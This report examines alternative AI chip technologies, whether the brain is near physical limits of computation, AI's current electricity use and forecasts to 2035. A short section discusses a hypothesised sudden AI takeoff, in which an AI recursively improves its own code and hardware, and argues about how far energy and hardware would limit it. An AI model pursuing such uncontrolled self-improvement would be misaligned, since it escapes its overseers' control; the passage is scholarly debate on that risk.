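Photonic processors multiply with light. A modulator that lets through a fraction of a beam multiplies the beam's brightness by that fraction, and a detector that collects several beams adds their brightnesses. Light crosses the chip with little loss, but the chip still needs lasers, modulators and the same converters as an analog array, and it usually keeps its parameters in ordinary electronic memory.

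The American company Lightmatter reported in 2025 that its photonic processor ran established neural networks with accuracy close to that of digital chips. According to the company, the complete package performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 × 10¹² operations per joule. NVIDIA's A100 offered nearly the same efficiency in 2020, and the B200 offers almost three times as much. Light is more useful for carrying data between chips, where it replaces longer wires and needs no high-precision conversion.

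### Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate the way neurons communicate. Their circuits send brief pulses, called spikes, only when there is something to signal, so a network in which few neurons are active at once can skip most of its computation. The chips also keep parameters in small memories next to the circuits that use them.

Most neuromorphic chips are ordinary digital CMOS. Mamaluy and colleagues point out that such chips can't exceed the limits of CMOS devices, and that any saving depends on how sparse the task is. Using the makers' specifications, Katti and colleagues list 15 × 10¹² operations per joule for Intel's Loihi 2 and 6.4 × 10¹² for SpiNNaker2. Both are more efficient than the H100. Loihi 2 is 1.5 to 2 times as efficient as Rubin at 8 bits, while SpiNNaker2 is slightly less efficient than Rubin.

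Scale and software matter more than these ratios. Loihi 2 performs about 34 trillion operations per second, roughly a sixtieth of an H100's dense 8-bit speed. Spiking networks are also hard to train, and companies have built their models and software around dense matrix multiplication. Katti and colleagues expect neuromorphic chips to be most useful in robots, drones and sensors, and don't expect them to join GPUs in data centres soon.

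### Thermodynamic chips

Thermodynamic chips use thermal noise to compute, whereas other chips need signals well above it. Some AI methods draw random samples from a complicated probability distribution, and a digital chip needs many operations to produce each sample. A noisy circuit fluctuates between states on its own, visiting a state of energy E with a probability proportional to e^(−E/kT). Engineers set the connections between the circuit's parts so that these probabilities match the distribution they want, then let the circuit fluctuate and read its state as a sample.

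Melanson and colleagues (2025), in *Thermodynamic computing system for AI applications*, connected eight such circuits on a board and used them to draw samples and invert small matrices. This showed that the principle works, but did not demonstrate an energy saving over a GPU. In 2025 the start-up Extropic estimated that its design could match GPUs on a simple test, generating tiny images, with about one ten-thousandth of the energy. The estimate came from modelling a future device. Running a large language model would require a different algorithm from today's, or a hybrid in which digital chips did much of the computation.

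### What could matter before 2035

New chip technologies take a long time to reach volume production. Researchers at Berkeley built the first FinFETs in the late 1990s, and Intel began selling chips with them in 2012. Even refining existing transistors takes years. IBM demonstrated a 2-nanometre chip in 2021, yet Rubin still uses a 3-nanometre process five years later. IBM unveiled its newest process in June 2026 and expects it to reach the market in about five years at the earliest (Lee, 2026, *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*). To supply a sizeable share of AI computing by 2035, a technology would probably need a convincing full-scale chip by about 2030.

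In-memory computing has the best chance of cutting AI's energy use, because it reduces the energy used to read memory and some versions use memory that foundries already make. It would most likely serve inference on small or medium-sized models. Adiabatic circuits have the next-best chance. They run on ordinary silicon, so designers could add them to parts of a conventional chip, but they would first have to save much more than 30% of the energy at useful speeds. Superconducting and thermodynamic processors are unlikely to carry much AI work before 2035, since their developers still have to scale them up by many orders of magnitude. If accelerators improve by 30–40% a year, any of these alternatives that takes five years to reach the market must start with a four- to fivefold advantage to match them.

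| Hardware | Maturity in 2026 | Measured gain over current accelerators | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adiabatic CMOS | Test chip with simple circuits | None; about 30% less energy than a regular chip on the same task (company result) | Low speed, extra area and oscillator losses |
| Superconducting | 4-bit processor | None; 20–35 times per device, after an allowance for cooling | Few devices per chip, little memory |
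| Analog in-memory | Research chips | 0.3–1.3 times Rubin's 8-bit peak | Storage density, variation between cells, conversion |
| Photonic | Prototype that runs neural networks | About 0.4 times the B200's 16-bit peak (company result) | Lasers, modulators and conversion |
| Digital neuromorphic | Research chips and early products | 0.7–2 times Rubin's 8-bit peak (makers' specifications) | Training, software and low throughput |
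| Thermodynamic | Small prototypes | None | No method yet for large models |

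## Is the human brain close to the limit of efficient computation?

On a middle estimate of its computing power, the brain performs about 36 times as many operations per joule as a data centre full of 2026 chips. But if each signal between neurons is equivalent to one multiplication and one addition, the brain uses 150,000 to 400,000 times as much energy as the Landauer limit requires. Jacob Cannell, a programmer who runs a market for renting GPUs, argues that practical machines can't be much more efficient than the brain, so better hardware is unlikely to make AI improve suddenly. The first version of his physical argument fails, but conventional chips may still reach their limit at an efficiency within about two orders of magnitude of the brain's.

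### How much the brain computes

The brain runs on about 20 watts. Effortful tasks use only 5% more energy than rest, according to a research review described in Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025).

The usual way to estimate the brain's computation is to multiply the number of synapses (connections between neurons) by how often each one passes a signal and by how many operations a computer would need to reproduce the effect of one signal. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Cannell uses 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, one signal per synapse every two seconds, and between one and ten operations per signal. That gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

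Other estimates are higher mainly because they count more of the biology. Sharma gives a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The low end counts only signals that cross synapses. Including the processing in a neuron's branches before the neuron fires raises the estimate, and including slower chemical signals and non-neuronal cells raises it further. Nobody knows how much of this detail matters for thinking.

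Joe Carlsmith compared several methods of estimating this in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ is less than 10%. Modelling the brain's mechanisms gave him a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Cannell considers the middle of Carlsmith's distribution reasonable but thinks poorly informed estimates made the distribution too wide.

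The Landauer limit sets a loose upper bound on how much the brain can compute. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts is enough to erase 6.7 × 10²¹ bits a second, so if every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more than about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. In an interview with Open Philanthropy, the physicist Jared Kaplan compared such bounds to using the world's population to limit the number of fraudulent votes in a US election. He still found them a useful answer to people who say nobody has any idea how much the brain computes.

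Dividing these estimates by 20 watts gives the brain's FLOP/J:

| Brain's computation (FLOP/s) | FLOP/J | Brain's efficiency relative to a Rubin data centre | CMOS ceiling relative to the brain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹¹ | 0.4 times | 2,400 times |
| 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10¹² | 4 times | 240 times |
| 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ | 36 times | 24 times |
| 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 360 times | 2.4 times |
| 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 3,600 times | 0.24 times |

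The Rubin comparison assumes dense 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, with the same overheads as the GB200 site, giving about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J. Sharma assumes a similar figure, 10¹² FLOP/J. The last column uses Ho and colleagues' ceiling, converted to 8-bit arithmetic (1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J). This column somewhat overstates the room for improvement, because the ceiling covers only arithmetic, while the brain's 20 watts also power its memory and wiring. The data centre's power, however, includes cooling, which the rest of the body provides for the brain. Counting the whole body's 100 watts would make the brain five times less efficient.

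These figures divide the number of operations a computer would need for a task by the energy a brain uses to do it, so they apply only to tasks that brains do well. For example, someone who takes ten seconds to multiply two numbers in their head achieves 0.005 FLOP/J.

### Cannell's argument

Cannell tries to show that the brain's 20 watts (he uses 10) are close to the least that any conventional machine of its size could manage:

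1. A bit must stand out from thermal noise. This takes about 0.1 electronvolts if some errors are acceptable and 1 electronvolt if they aren't. (An electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, or 56 times the Landauer limit at room temperature.)
2. A wire is a row of tiles about a nanometre long, which is roughly the quantum wavelength of an electron at that energy. Each time a bit moves to the next tile, its energy turns into heat.
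3. A millimetre of wire contains a million tiles, so sending a bit that far takes roughly 10 to 100 fJ.
4. The brain has about a billion metres of wiring, which carries around 10 bits a second. At the higher energy, this takes 1 watt.
5. Synapses need another 0.1 to 1 watt. Cannell treats each one as an analog multiplier with 8-bit precision. Noise grows with the square root of the number of particles that carry a signal, so telling 256 levels apart takes 256², or about 65,000, particles. At 0.1 electronvolts each, a multiplication uses over 6,000 electronvolts.

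The total is 1 to 2 watts, within a factor of ten of what the brain uses. Cannell also estimates that 2021 GPUs were one to two orders of magnitude from their own limits. His figure for wires is close to that of real chips, which use about 100 fJ to send a bit one millimetre.

He has a separate explanation for why GPUs do worse than brains. A synapse stores a parameter where the brain uses it, but a GPU must fetch parameters from memory. Moving 10¹⁵ bits, roughly a brain's worth of parameters, over three centimetres of wire takes 3,000 joules, so moving them 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. A cluster can reduce this to 300 watts per copy by running a thousand copies of the same model at once.

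### Does a wire have a minimum energy?

Thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. DaemonicSigil's forum post *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy.

In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), Steven Byrnes argues that it is a coincidence that chip wires use about as much energy as Cannell's formula predicts. He calculates that a signal of about 0.7 millivolts would stand out from the noise in a wire. But the transistor at the far end needs around 500 millivolts to switch reliably, and chips use the same voltage for both. Because energy depends on the square of voltage, the wires use about 500,000 times more energy than carrying the signal alone would require.

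Byrnes also rejects modelling a wire as a row of tiles. If the voltage at one end of a 100-micrometre wire rises over a tenth of a nanosecond, the voltage along the rest of the wire rises at almost the same time, because electrical signals cross it in far less time than that. Neighbouring parts of the wire therefore never hold different bits, so there is no old bit to erase as the new one arrives.

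Real cables support Byrnes. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), a commenter called spxtr considered 100 metres of rigid coaxial cable carrying a 5 GHz signal. With 1 watt going in, 0.094 watts come out and the rest becomes heat. In theory, such a cable can carry up to 160 billion bits a second, which would make the loss about 0.06 fJ per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's lower figure of 10 fJ. No real receiver would extract that many bits, but even at 5 billion bits a second the loss would be only 1.8 fJ. Cannell replied that actual coaxial links use 1 to 5 fJ, which is still below 10. An estimate he cites for nerve fibres with an insulating sheath works out at about 5 fJ, so some of the brain's own wires are below 10 fJ too.

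Optical links also beat the supposed minimum over long distances. Cannell cites one that uses 5,000 fJ per bit, which over a metre is 5 fJ per millimetre. He had excluded optical and superconducting links from his bound from the start, arguing that light's wavelength is about a thousand times too large for the short wires inside a chip. Byrnes agrees that nobody has a plan for replacing most on-chip wiring with optics. He also describes ways to lower wire voltages, such as putting a microscopic voltage converter at every transistor or inventing a switch that works at one millivolt. These methods break no physical law, but he doesn't expect them in commercial chips soon.

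Cannell later regretted calling his figure for wire energy "fundamental". He now presents it as a trade-off in which wires that use less energy have to be larger or slower, and he thinks it significant that evolution and engineers arrived at similar values. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had offered a $250 prize for checking Cannell's claims, was initially sympathetic to them. After the contest he judged the tile model "likely invalid", though he described himself as a layman and still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

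### How far the brain is from the Landauer limit

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI is likely to cause human extinction, wrote in 2021 that the brain uses around half a million times as much energy as thermodynamics requires. In the prize discussion, he pointed out that each signal crossing a synapse releases some 10,000 molecules, which the cell must collect again, and sends thousands of ions through membranes that must pump them back. He couldn't see how a process with so many irreversible steps could be near the limit.

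His number holds up well. At 10¹⁴ signals a second, the brain uses 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules per signal, enough to erase about 70 million bits at the Landauer limit. If each signal does the work of an 8-bit multiplication and addition, which would erase about 170 to 440 bits in an ordinary digital circuit, the brain uses 150,000 to 400,000 times the minimum energy. The factor falls to between 1,700 and 4,400 if each erasure dissipates the 64 kT that a chip needs for reliability.

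Cannell answers that the molecules aren't wasted, because an analog signal needs many particles to be precise. But physics doesn't require the multiplication to be analog. DaemonicSigil puts the minimum for a digital 8-bit multiplication at 0.32 electronvolts. Cannell rightly objected that this is far too low for a practical circuit, because it ignores the intermediate steps and the wiring. If the multiplication takes 140 to 320 erasures at 64 kT each, it uses about 230 to 530 electronvolts before wiring, which is still less than a tenth of Cannell's figure for a synapse.

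DaemonicSigil also noted that a circuit can in principle recover the energy that makes a bit reliable and dissipate only the Landauer minimum. Cannell replied that no conventional computer does this, and that reversible computers may never be practical. He conceded that he should say the brain is near the limits "for conventional computation", a qualifier he had sometimes left out.

The brain could be highly optimised for energy use and still be far from the Landauer limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert presumes that the brain is highly optimised for energy because it uses so much of the body's supply. Jess Riedel, another physicist, thinks it very unlikely that the brain is near the Landauer limit. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020) gives his example of biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate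 about five bits. Engineers can also use materials that were not available to evolution, which had to work with cells, salt water and proteins.

### What follows for a sudden takeoff

Yudkowsky expects that an AI slightly more capable than people could rewrite its own code, use the improved version to make further improvements, and eventually design far better hardware, perhaps using molecular machines. Cannell (2023) calls such a rapid rise from the abilities of one human to those of a civilisation "foom" in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*.

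Cannell argues against this in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) and the discussion below it. He divides the possible gains into better software, better chips from existing factories, and entirely new ways of manufacturing. Hardware that matches the brain has used up most of the available gains if the brain is near the practical limit, but would still have a millionfold improvement ahead if the brain were a million times less efficient than hardware could be. Cannell adds that molecular machines would be no more efficient than living cells, so new manufacturing wouldn't help much either.

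The table gives some support to the claim about chips without relying on his wire argument. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the best CMOS that Ho and colleagues foresee would be only about 24 times as efficient as the brain.

But AI can match people's abilities long before its hardware matches the brain's efficiency. If it did so on Rubin chips, efficiency could still improve by a factor of about 840 before reaching the CMOS ceiling. A better reason to doubt a sudden takeoff through hardware is the time needed to design and manufacture better chips. In a comment on *Brain Efficiency*, Byrnes says he leaves them out of scenarios lasting days or weeks for this reason. It would apply even if the brain were a million times less efficient than the physical limit.

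An AI can also use more power than a brain. Another commenter, Vaniver, compares brains to birds, which fly further per calorie than aeroplanes. Fuel is cheap, so airlines can use a less efficient machine that crosses the Atlantic faster. Cannell himself estimated that 1,000 GPUs could run 1,000 brain-sized agents on 1 kW each, with power and cooling costing about $2,000 a year per agent. Byrnes notes that even at a thousand times the brain's power, the electricity would cost less than the minimum wage. That much power is about 20 kW, which costs $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A 1 GW site of Rubin chips could sustain about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, equivalent to 1.4 million brains if each performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 14,000 if each performs 10¹⁷.

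Cannell accepts that energy probably won't be a tight constraint on the first human-level AI. He thinks it will matter later, when people want to run very large numbers of such systems or much more capable ones. If each system used 20 kW, 250 million of them would need 5 terawatts, which is more than the world's electricity output.

### The part that physics can't settle

Energy per operation doesn't measure how much each operation achieves, so even a brain with perfectly efficient synapses could be running a wasteful algorithm. Engineers have removed large parts of trained neural networks with little effect on what the networks can do, and brains may have similar redundancy.

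Cannell's evidence that it isn't comes mostly from vision and games. People recognise objects in 100 milliseconds to a second, which leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred steps between groups of neurons. Artificial networks trained on images develop early processing stages like those in the visual cortex, which suggests that evolution and engineers found similar solutions. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed about 40,000 games of Go to match a human champion, roughly as many as Cannell estimates a professional plays in ten years. It also examined far more future positions per move than a person can.

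Such similarities are weak evidence that no better algorithm exists. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, so evolution could hardly have used a method that needs thousands of sequential steps, even if it took far fewer operations overall. A reply under *Brain Efficiency* suggests that such a method might exist for image processing, and chips run fast enough to use it.

Cannell calls his software argument "softer and less quantitative" than his hardware argument, and expects some room for improvement. He also thinks the main obstacle to human-level AI in 2022 was that nobody knew the right algorithms, since 1,000 GPUs already had enough computing power. If so, a discovery in software could have produced a large jump in ability without any change in chips or power supply.

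## How much energy does AI use now?

A chatbot uses less than one watt-hour to answer a short question, while a coding agent can use a hundred or more to carry out one instruction. AI-focused data centres used about 155 TWh in 2025, or 0.5% of the world's electricity. Ordinary text questions account for only a few per cent of that, and companies haven't published enough data to show what the rest is used for.

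### A short question

Google has published the most detailed account of the energy used by a single query. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) gives 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant in May 2025. Accelerators used 0.14 Wh of this, and the servers' ordinary processors and memory used 0.06 Wh. The remaining 0.04 Wh went to other needs, such as spare machines and cooling. A narrower method from earlier studies gives 0.10 Wh for the same prompts. The median is also a poor basis for estimating total energy use, because a small number of very long prompts could make the average much higher.

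*Key Questions on Energy and AI* (International Energy Agency [IEA], 2026) lists two other figures alongside Google's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that the average ChatGPT query used 0.34 Wh, but didn't explain what this included. Microsoft Research calculated a median of 0.34 Wh for models with more than 200 billion parameters.

Ostrovsky's figure of 0.6 Wh for a reply to a 100-word message is higher, at least partly because it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. Ostrovsky also estimates that one reply takes roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP. As a rough check, a data centre full of H100s at 40% utilisation delivers 2.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP/J, so the reply would take about 430 joules, or 0.12 Wh. Utilisation is often lower when chips generate text, and at 10% and the same power the reply would take 0.48 Wh. The published figures are therefore about what we would expect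 from the hardware.

### Long inputs and reasoning

Epoch AI has estimated that a query with 7,500 words of input takes about 2.5 Wh and one with 75,000 words takes about 40 Wh, according to Our World in Data. Ten times as much text takes about 16 times as much energy because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

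Models that reason before answering write long chains of intermediate text, and agents call a model several times to complete a task. The IEA's figures for both cover only the GPUs. Hannah Ritchie's Our World in Data article *How much electricity does AI consume?* suggests roughly doubling these figures, because GPUs use 50–60% of the energy in large, efficient data centres. The last column of the table shows the doubled figures.

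| Task | GPUs alone (Wh) | Whole facility (Wh) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text reply, 70-billion-parameter model | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Text reply, 235-billion-parameter model | 0.31 | 0.6 |
| Agentic task, no reasoning | 1.14 | 2 |
| Text reply with reasoning, 70-billion-parameter model | 7.6 | 15 |
| Agentic task with reasoning | 50 | 100 |

Turning on reasoning made the same 70-billion-parameter model use about 150 times as much energy per reply. The text figures come from a standard benchmark of open models, which doesn't imitate how a company would serve millions of users. The IEA derived the agentic figures by scaling up the benchmark results to a task with four to six model calls, and it presents them only as orders of magnitude.

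### Coding agents

A coding agent reads files, writes code, runs it and reads the results, calling the model again at each step. Every call includes the whole conversation so far. To avoid reprocessing that text, the provider stores the model's intermediate results in a cache. The model still has to read the cache to generate each new token, which takes energy.

Two analyses of real logs show how much of an agent's work is this re-reading. In *The real energy use of agentic AI* (Skeptical Science, 2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather examined eight weeks of his own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues studied ten weeks of one engineer's work with the same tool in *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026).

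| | Hausfather | Vartziotis and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human prompts | 1,138 | 994 |
| Model calls | 14,000 | 3,800 |
| Tokens processed | 3.2 billion | 0.99 billion |
| Share re-read from cache | 96% | 95% |
| Estimated energy | 170 kWh (range 70–330) | 250 kWh |
| Energy per prompt | 150 Wh | 250 Wh |
| Energy per model call | 12 Wh | 65 Wh |

At Google's 0.24 Wh per prompt, Hausfather's eight weeks would have used about 0.3 kWh. His estimate is some 600 times higher.

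The token counts are reliable, but neither analysis measured energy. Hausfather assumed that re-reading a token takes a tenth as much energy as processing a new one, because Anthropic charges a tenth of the price. Vartziotis and colleagues calculated the energy needed to read the cache. The typical call in their logs generated 389 tokens with about 154,000 tokens of context, so the model looked up stored results about 60 million times. They estimated that this call used 11.5 Wh. It would have used 0.66 Wh if re-reading took no energy, and 30 Wh if the model had reprocessed the entire context.

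They had checked their formula only against requests with 500 tokens of input, far shorter than these. EcoLogits, a widely used alternative, doesn't count input and gives 10 kWh for the same ten weeks, 25 times less. That is almost certainly too low for an agent that reads 260 cached tokens for each one it writes, but nobody outside the AI companies can say whether 250 kWh is right.

In their logs, the amount of text re-read per call grew more than fivefold over a session, mostly because each new task included the history of earlier ones. Starting every task in a fresh session would have cut their estimate by about 60%.

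Researchers have directly measured the energy use of agents on their own hardware. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports that an agent running alone on Blackwell GPUs used 63 times as much energy per output token as a fully loaded server. The GPUs sat idle while the agent's tools ran, and they had no other requests to process alongside the agent's. A commercial provider can use that spare capacity for other customers' requests, so its extra energy use per token should be much smaller. Energy per step also rose as the context grew, which supports the general point about re-reading the context.

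Token counts alone can mislead about energy use. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) compares three coding systems, and the one that processed the fewest tokens used the most energy.

### The world total

According to the IEA, all data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, while consumption at AI-focused data centres, which have large numbers of accelerators, rose by 50%. Our World in Data gives the IEA's 2025 figure for AI-focused sites as 155 TWh, so they must have used about 103 TWh in 2024 and accounted for roughly three-quarters of the sector's growth in 2025.

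The IEA starts from the number of servers that manufacturers ship and estimates how much power they draw. Other methods give similar results for the United States. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* lists 183 TWh from the IEA for 2024 and 177–192 TWh from EPRI, which works from data-centre construction projects.

Global estimates vary more. IANS's *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026) reports estimates of 447 TWh for 2025 and 565 TWh for 2026. S&P Global's figure for 2025 is 788 TWh, but it includes cryptocurrency mining, which probably used 150–200 TWh. S&P also calculates use from data centres' installed capacity, so its result depends heavily on the share of that capacity it assumes they use.

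### Why 155 TWh and 30 GW are compatible

Epoch AI estimates that AI had a power capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025. It multiplied the number of AI chips sold since 2022 by their rated power, and then by 2.5 to account for the rest of the facility. Drawing 30 GW all year would consume 263 TWh. The IEA's 155 TWh corresponds to an average of 18 GW.

The two figures measure different things, which explains most of the gap. Epoch AI's figure is for capacity at the end of 2025, after a year of rapid growth. If capacity grew by 50%, as the IEA estimates consumption did, it started the year at 20 GW and averaged 25 GW. If it doubled, it started at 15 GW and averaged 22 GW. Epoch AI also estimates that large AI data centres draw only 60–80% of their capacity on average.

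| | Power (GW) |
| --- | --- |
| Epoch AI's capacity at the end of 2025 | 30 |
| Average capacity during 2025 | 22–25 |
| Average draw, at 60–80% of capacity | 13–20 |
| IEA's 155 TWh, averaged over the year | 18 |

The IEA's figure is in the upper part of the resulting range. Differences in definition could move either number by a few gigawatts. Epoch AI counts chips that manufacturers have sold but customers may not have switched on yet, and it leaves out smaller chipmakers. The IEA's category covers whole data centres, so it should include ordinary servers at AI sites and leave out accelerators at other sites.

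### Training, experiments and inference

No major developer publishes its energy use for training and inference separately. The IEA says the balance has "shifted decisively from training to inference", but it gives no percentages.

Final training runs use a small part of AI's electricity. Epoch AI estimates that the one for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used 0.31 TWh, or 0.2% of what AI-focused data centres use in a year. Our World in Data takes this as a sign that inference uses most of the electricity. But developers also need energy for experiments and abandoned models. Ostrovsky reports that final runs made up less than a quarter of research and development computing at each of OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai.

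To equal inference, development would have had to use half of the 155 TWh, which is enough for 250 runs the size of Grok 4's. If final runs were a quarter of development computing, about 62 companies would each have had to train such a model in 2025, or 25 companies if final runs were a tenth. Only a handful of developers worked at that scale, so inference probably used more than half the energy worldwide. At an individual frontier developer, development could easily use more than inference.

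Inference on this scale is hard to explain with chatbots alone. The IEA calculates that 10 billion queries a day, four times ChatGPT's reported traffic in mid-2025, would use about 3.6 TWh a year, even at a high estimate of 1 Wh each. That is 2% of the AI total. Ritchie calls the remainder the "missing" energy puzzle. She doesn't think this gap means the total is wrong, because the IEA didn't calculate the total from queries.

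Heavy use of coding agents doesn't explain the gap either. Ten million people using them at Hausfather's rate, 1.1 MWh a year each, would use 11 TWh, or 7% of the 2025 total. Video generation could account for more, because one clip can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a text reply. Ritchie thinks the largest share may go to AI that people hardly notice, such as search summaries, social media feeds, advertising, translation and features in office software. This is plausible, but the companies involved haven't released the figures needed to test it.

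### Energy per task is falling quickly

The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. Google reported that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in the 12 months to May 2025, which implies that the same kind of prompt took about 8 Wh a year earlier.

Better chips explain little of this, because their efficiency rises by only about 40% a year. According to research cited by the IEA, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Even if all of that gain carried over from training to inference, better chips and more efficient algorithms together would give a factor of about four. The rest has to come from the way companies run their models, for example by using smaller models for easy questions, processing more requests at once, caching, and lowering numerical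 precision.

Yearly gains can be smaller than tenfold. *AgentStop* (2026) cites gains of two to three times a year for models that run on people's own devices. Some of the savings in data centres can also happen only once. For example, after a provider has filled its servers with simultaneous requests, it can't save more that way.

### Why the total still rises

AI's total energy use is the number of tasks multiplied by the average energy per task. If AI's consumption rose 50% in a year while the energy for a fixed task fell tenfold, the amount of work, measured in those fixed tasks, must have grown 15-fold. The IEA reports that major providers tripled their active users over the past year. The average user would then account for about five times as much work as before.

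A small change in what people ask for can produce that. In the IEA's figures, an agentic task with reasoning takes 1,000 times as much energy as the simplest text reply. If one in a hundred of these simple requests became an agentic task, the average energy per request would rise 11-fold, enough to cancel a year's tenfold gain in efficiency. Agents also mean that demand is no longer limited by how much people can read, because they can keep producing and processing text that nobody reads. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) notes that today's data-centre electricity could generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year.

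Efficiency gains could themselves be causing the growth. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had raised Britain's coal consumption because people found so many new uses for cheaper power. This Jevons effect would occur in AI only if a tenfold fall in energy per task led people to run more than ten times as many tasks.

The evidence for this is mostly that efficiency and consumption have risen together. Hausfather notes that NVIDIA's chips have become about 150 times as efficient since 2016, yet AI's energy use has grown. He estimates that his eight weeks of coding would have used 950 kWh on 2020 hardware instead of 170 kWh. If the agents had needed that much energy, he might have run far fewer of them, which is how the effect would work for one person.

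But models also became far more capable over the same period, and many people would have started using them even if prices had stayed the same. ChatGPT grew from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to about a billion in June 2026. Separating the effect of price from that of capability would require evidence of how use changes when the same model gets cheaper. Mytton therefore says that cheaper inference will raise total consumption *if* demand is elastic enough.

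Mytton notes that demand for digital services grew rapidly in the 2010s while data centres' electricity use rose much more slowly, largely because companies moved their computing from inefficient server rooms to large cloud facilities. AI developers already use such facilities, so they can't make that saving again. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports that the IEA expects data centres to use roughly 1,000 TWh by 2030, even with substantial further efficiency gains.

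Shortages of memory chips, advanced packaging and grid connections currently limit how many accelerators companies can install, which makes the Jevons effect harder to detect. While customers are waiting for computing power, an operator that halves the energy per task will usually serve twice as many tasks on the same chips, so its electricity use will hardly change. Total consumption then depends largely on the number of working accelerators.

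## How much electricity will AI need by 2030 and 2035?

The IEA expects the world's data centres to use about 1,000 TWh in 2030, roughly twice the 2025 total, with AI-focused sites using about half. Forecasts for 2035 range from 700 to 2,350 TWh. If AI's power capacity instead doubled every year from late 2025, it would be large enough to use a quarter of the world's electricity by the end of 2030. Forecasters have been wrong in both directions. In 1999, two analysts predicted that computing would soon use half of American electricity, which was far too high, while some forecasts from 2025 already look too low.

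Forecasters project AI's electricity demand by estimating how many chips manufacturers will ship, adding up the data centres that developers plan to build, or extending past growth. Many combine these methods.

### Counting chips

Smith and colleagues, whose forecast for the United States Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory published in June 2026, get from chips to electricity in four steps:

1. Take the servers in use last year, add this year's shipments and subtract the machines that retire. AI servers last five years in the main scenario.
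2. Multiply by each server's average power. This is its power when busy times the share of time it is busy, plus its idle power times the rest.
3. Multiply by the 8,760 hours in a year.
4. Add storage and networking equipment, then multiply by PUE to cover cooling and other overheads.

For 2030 this gives nearly 19 million AI servers, which use about 357 TWh at an average of 2.1 kW each. Ordinary servers add about 68 TWh, and storage and networking about 52. Multiplying the sum by an average PUE of 1.36 gives 649 TWh, or 11.8% of US electricity. Smith and colleagues then varied the inputs:

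| Change to the main scenario | US data centres in 2030 (TWh) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 649 |
| 15% fewer accelerators | 578 |
| AI servers last four years instead of five | 590 |
| 15% more custom chips, such as Google's TPUs | 664 |
| Inference servers busy 30% of the time instead of 20%, and idle AI servers drawing 30% of rated power instead of 20% | 782 |
| Every input at its lowest or highest | 521 or 843 |

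The largest change comes from how heavily the servers are used. Suppose a busy server draws its full rated power. If it is busy 20% of the time and draws 20% of that power when idle, it averages 36% of its rating. If both numbers are 30%, it averages 51%.

Providers size their inference fleets for the busiest hours, so many servers are idle the rest of the time. Industry experts told Smith and colleagues that inference servers are probably no busier than ordinary company servers, and the team lowered its assumed utilization from 40% to 20%. It had no measurements to confirm either number. Google has claimed "100% utilization" even for its eight-year-old TPUs, which suggests that 20% may be too low while accelerators are scarce.

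Shipments are also hard to predict, because customers order chips only six months to two years ahead. The market research firm IDC has cut its forecast of 2030 accelerator shipments by as much as half but raised its revenue forecast, because manufacturers are selling fewer, larger chips. IDC now counts future high-end GPUs as multiples of NVIDIA's B300. Total power is easier to forecast than the number of chips, because the supply of silicon limits how many chips manufacturers can make and power grows with the area of silicon.

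Demand could exceed even the highest figure, 843 TWh, because none of the scenarios includes more GPUs than IDC expects. But the main scenario may be too high, because it places all the world's custom AI chips in the United States, although Google runs some of its TPUs in Asia and Europe.

The IEA also starts from server shipments. Its *Energy demand from AI*, from April 2025, projects that data centres will use 945 TWh worldwide in 2030, including about 430 TWh in the United States. Smith and colleagues' US figure is about 50% higher. They describe the two methods as broadly consistent and attribute the difference to assumptions about how many servers and accelerators manufacturers will ship.

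### Adding up planned projects

The energy research firm BloombergNEF tracks announced data centres and estimates how many will open, and when. Its *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) forecasts that American data centre capacity will reach 118 GW in 2030 and 194 GW in 2035. The 2035 figure is 83% higher than the firm's forecast from seven months earlier, mainly because the total capacity of announced projects had grown by another 101 GW.

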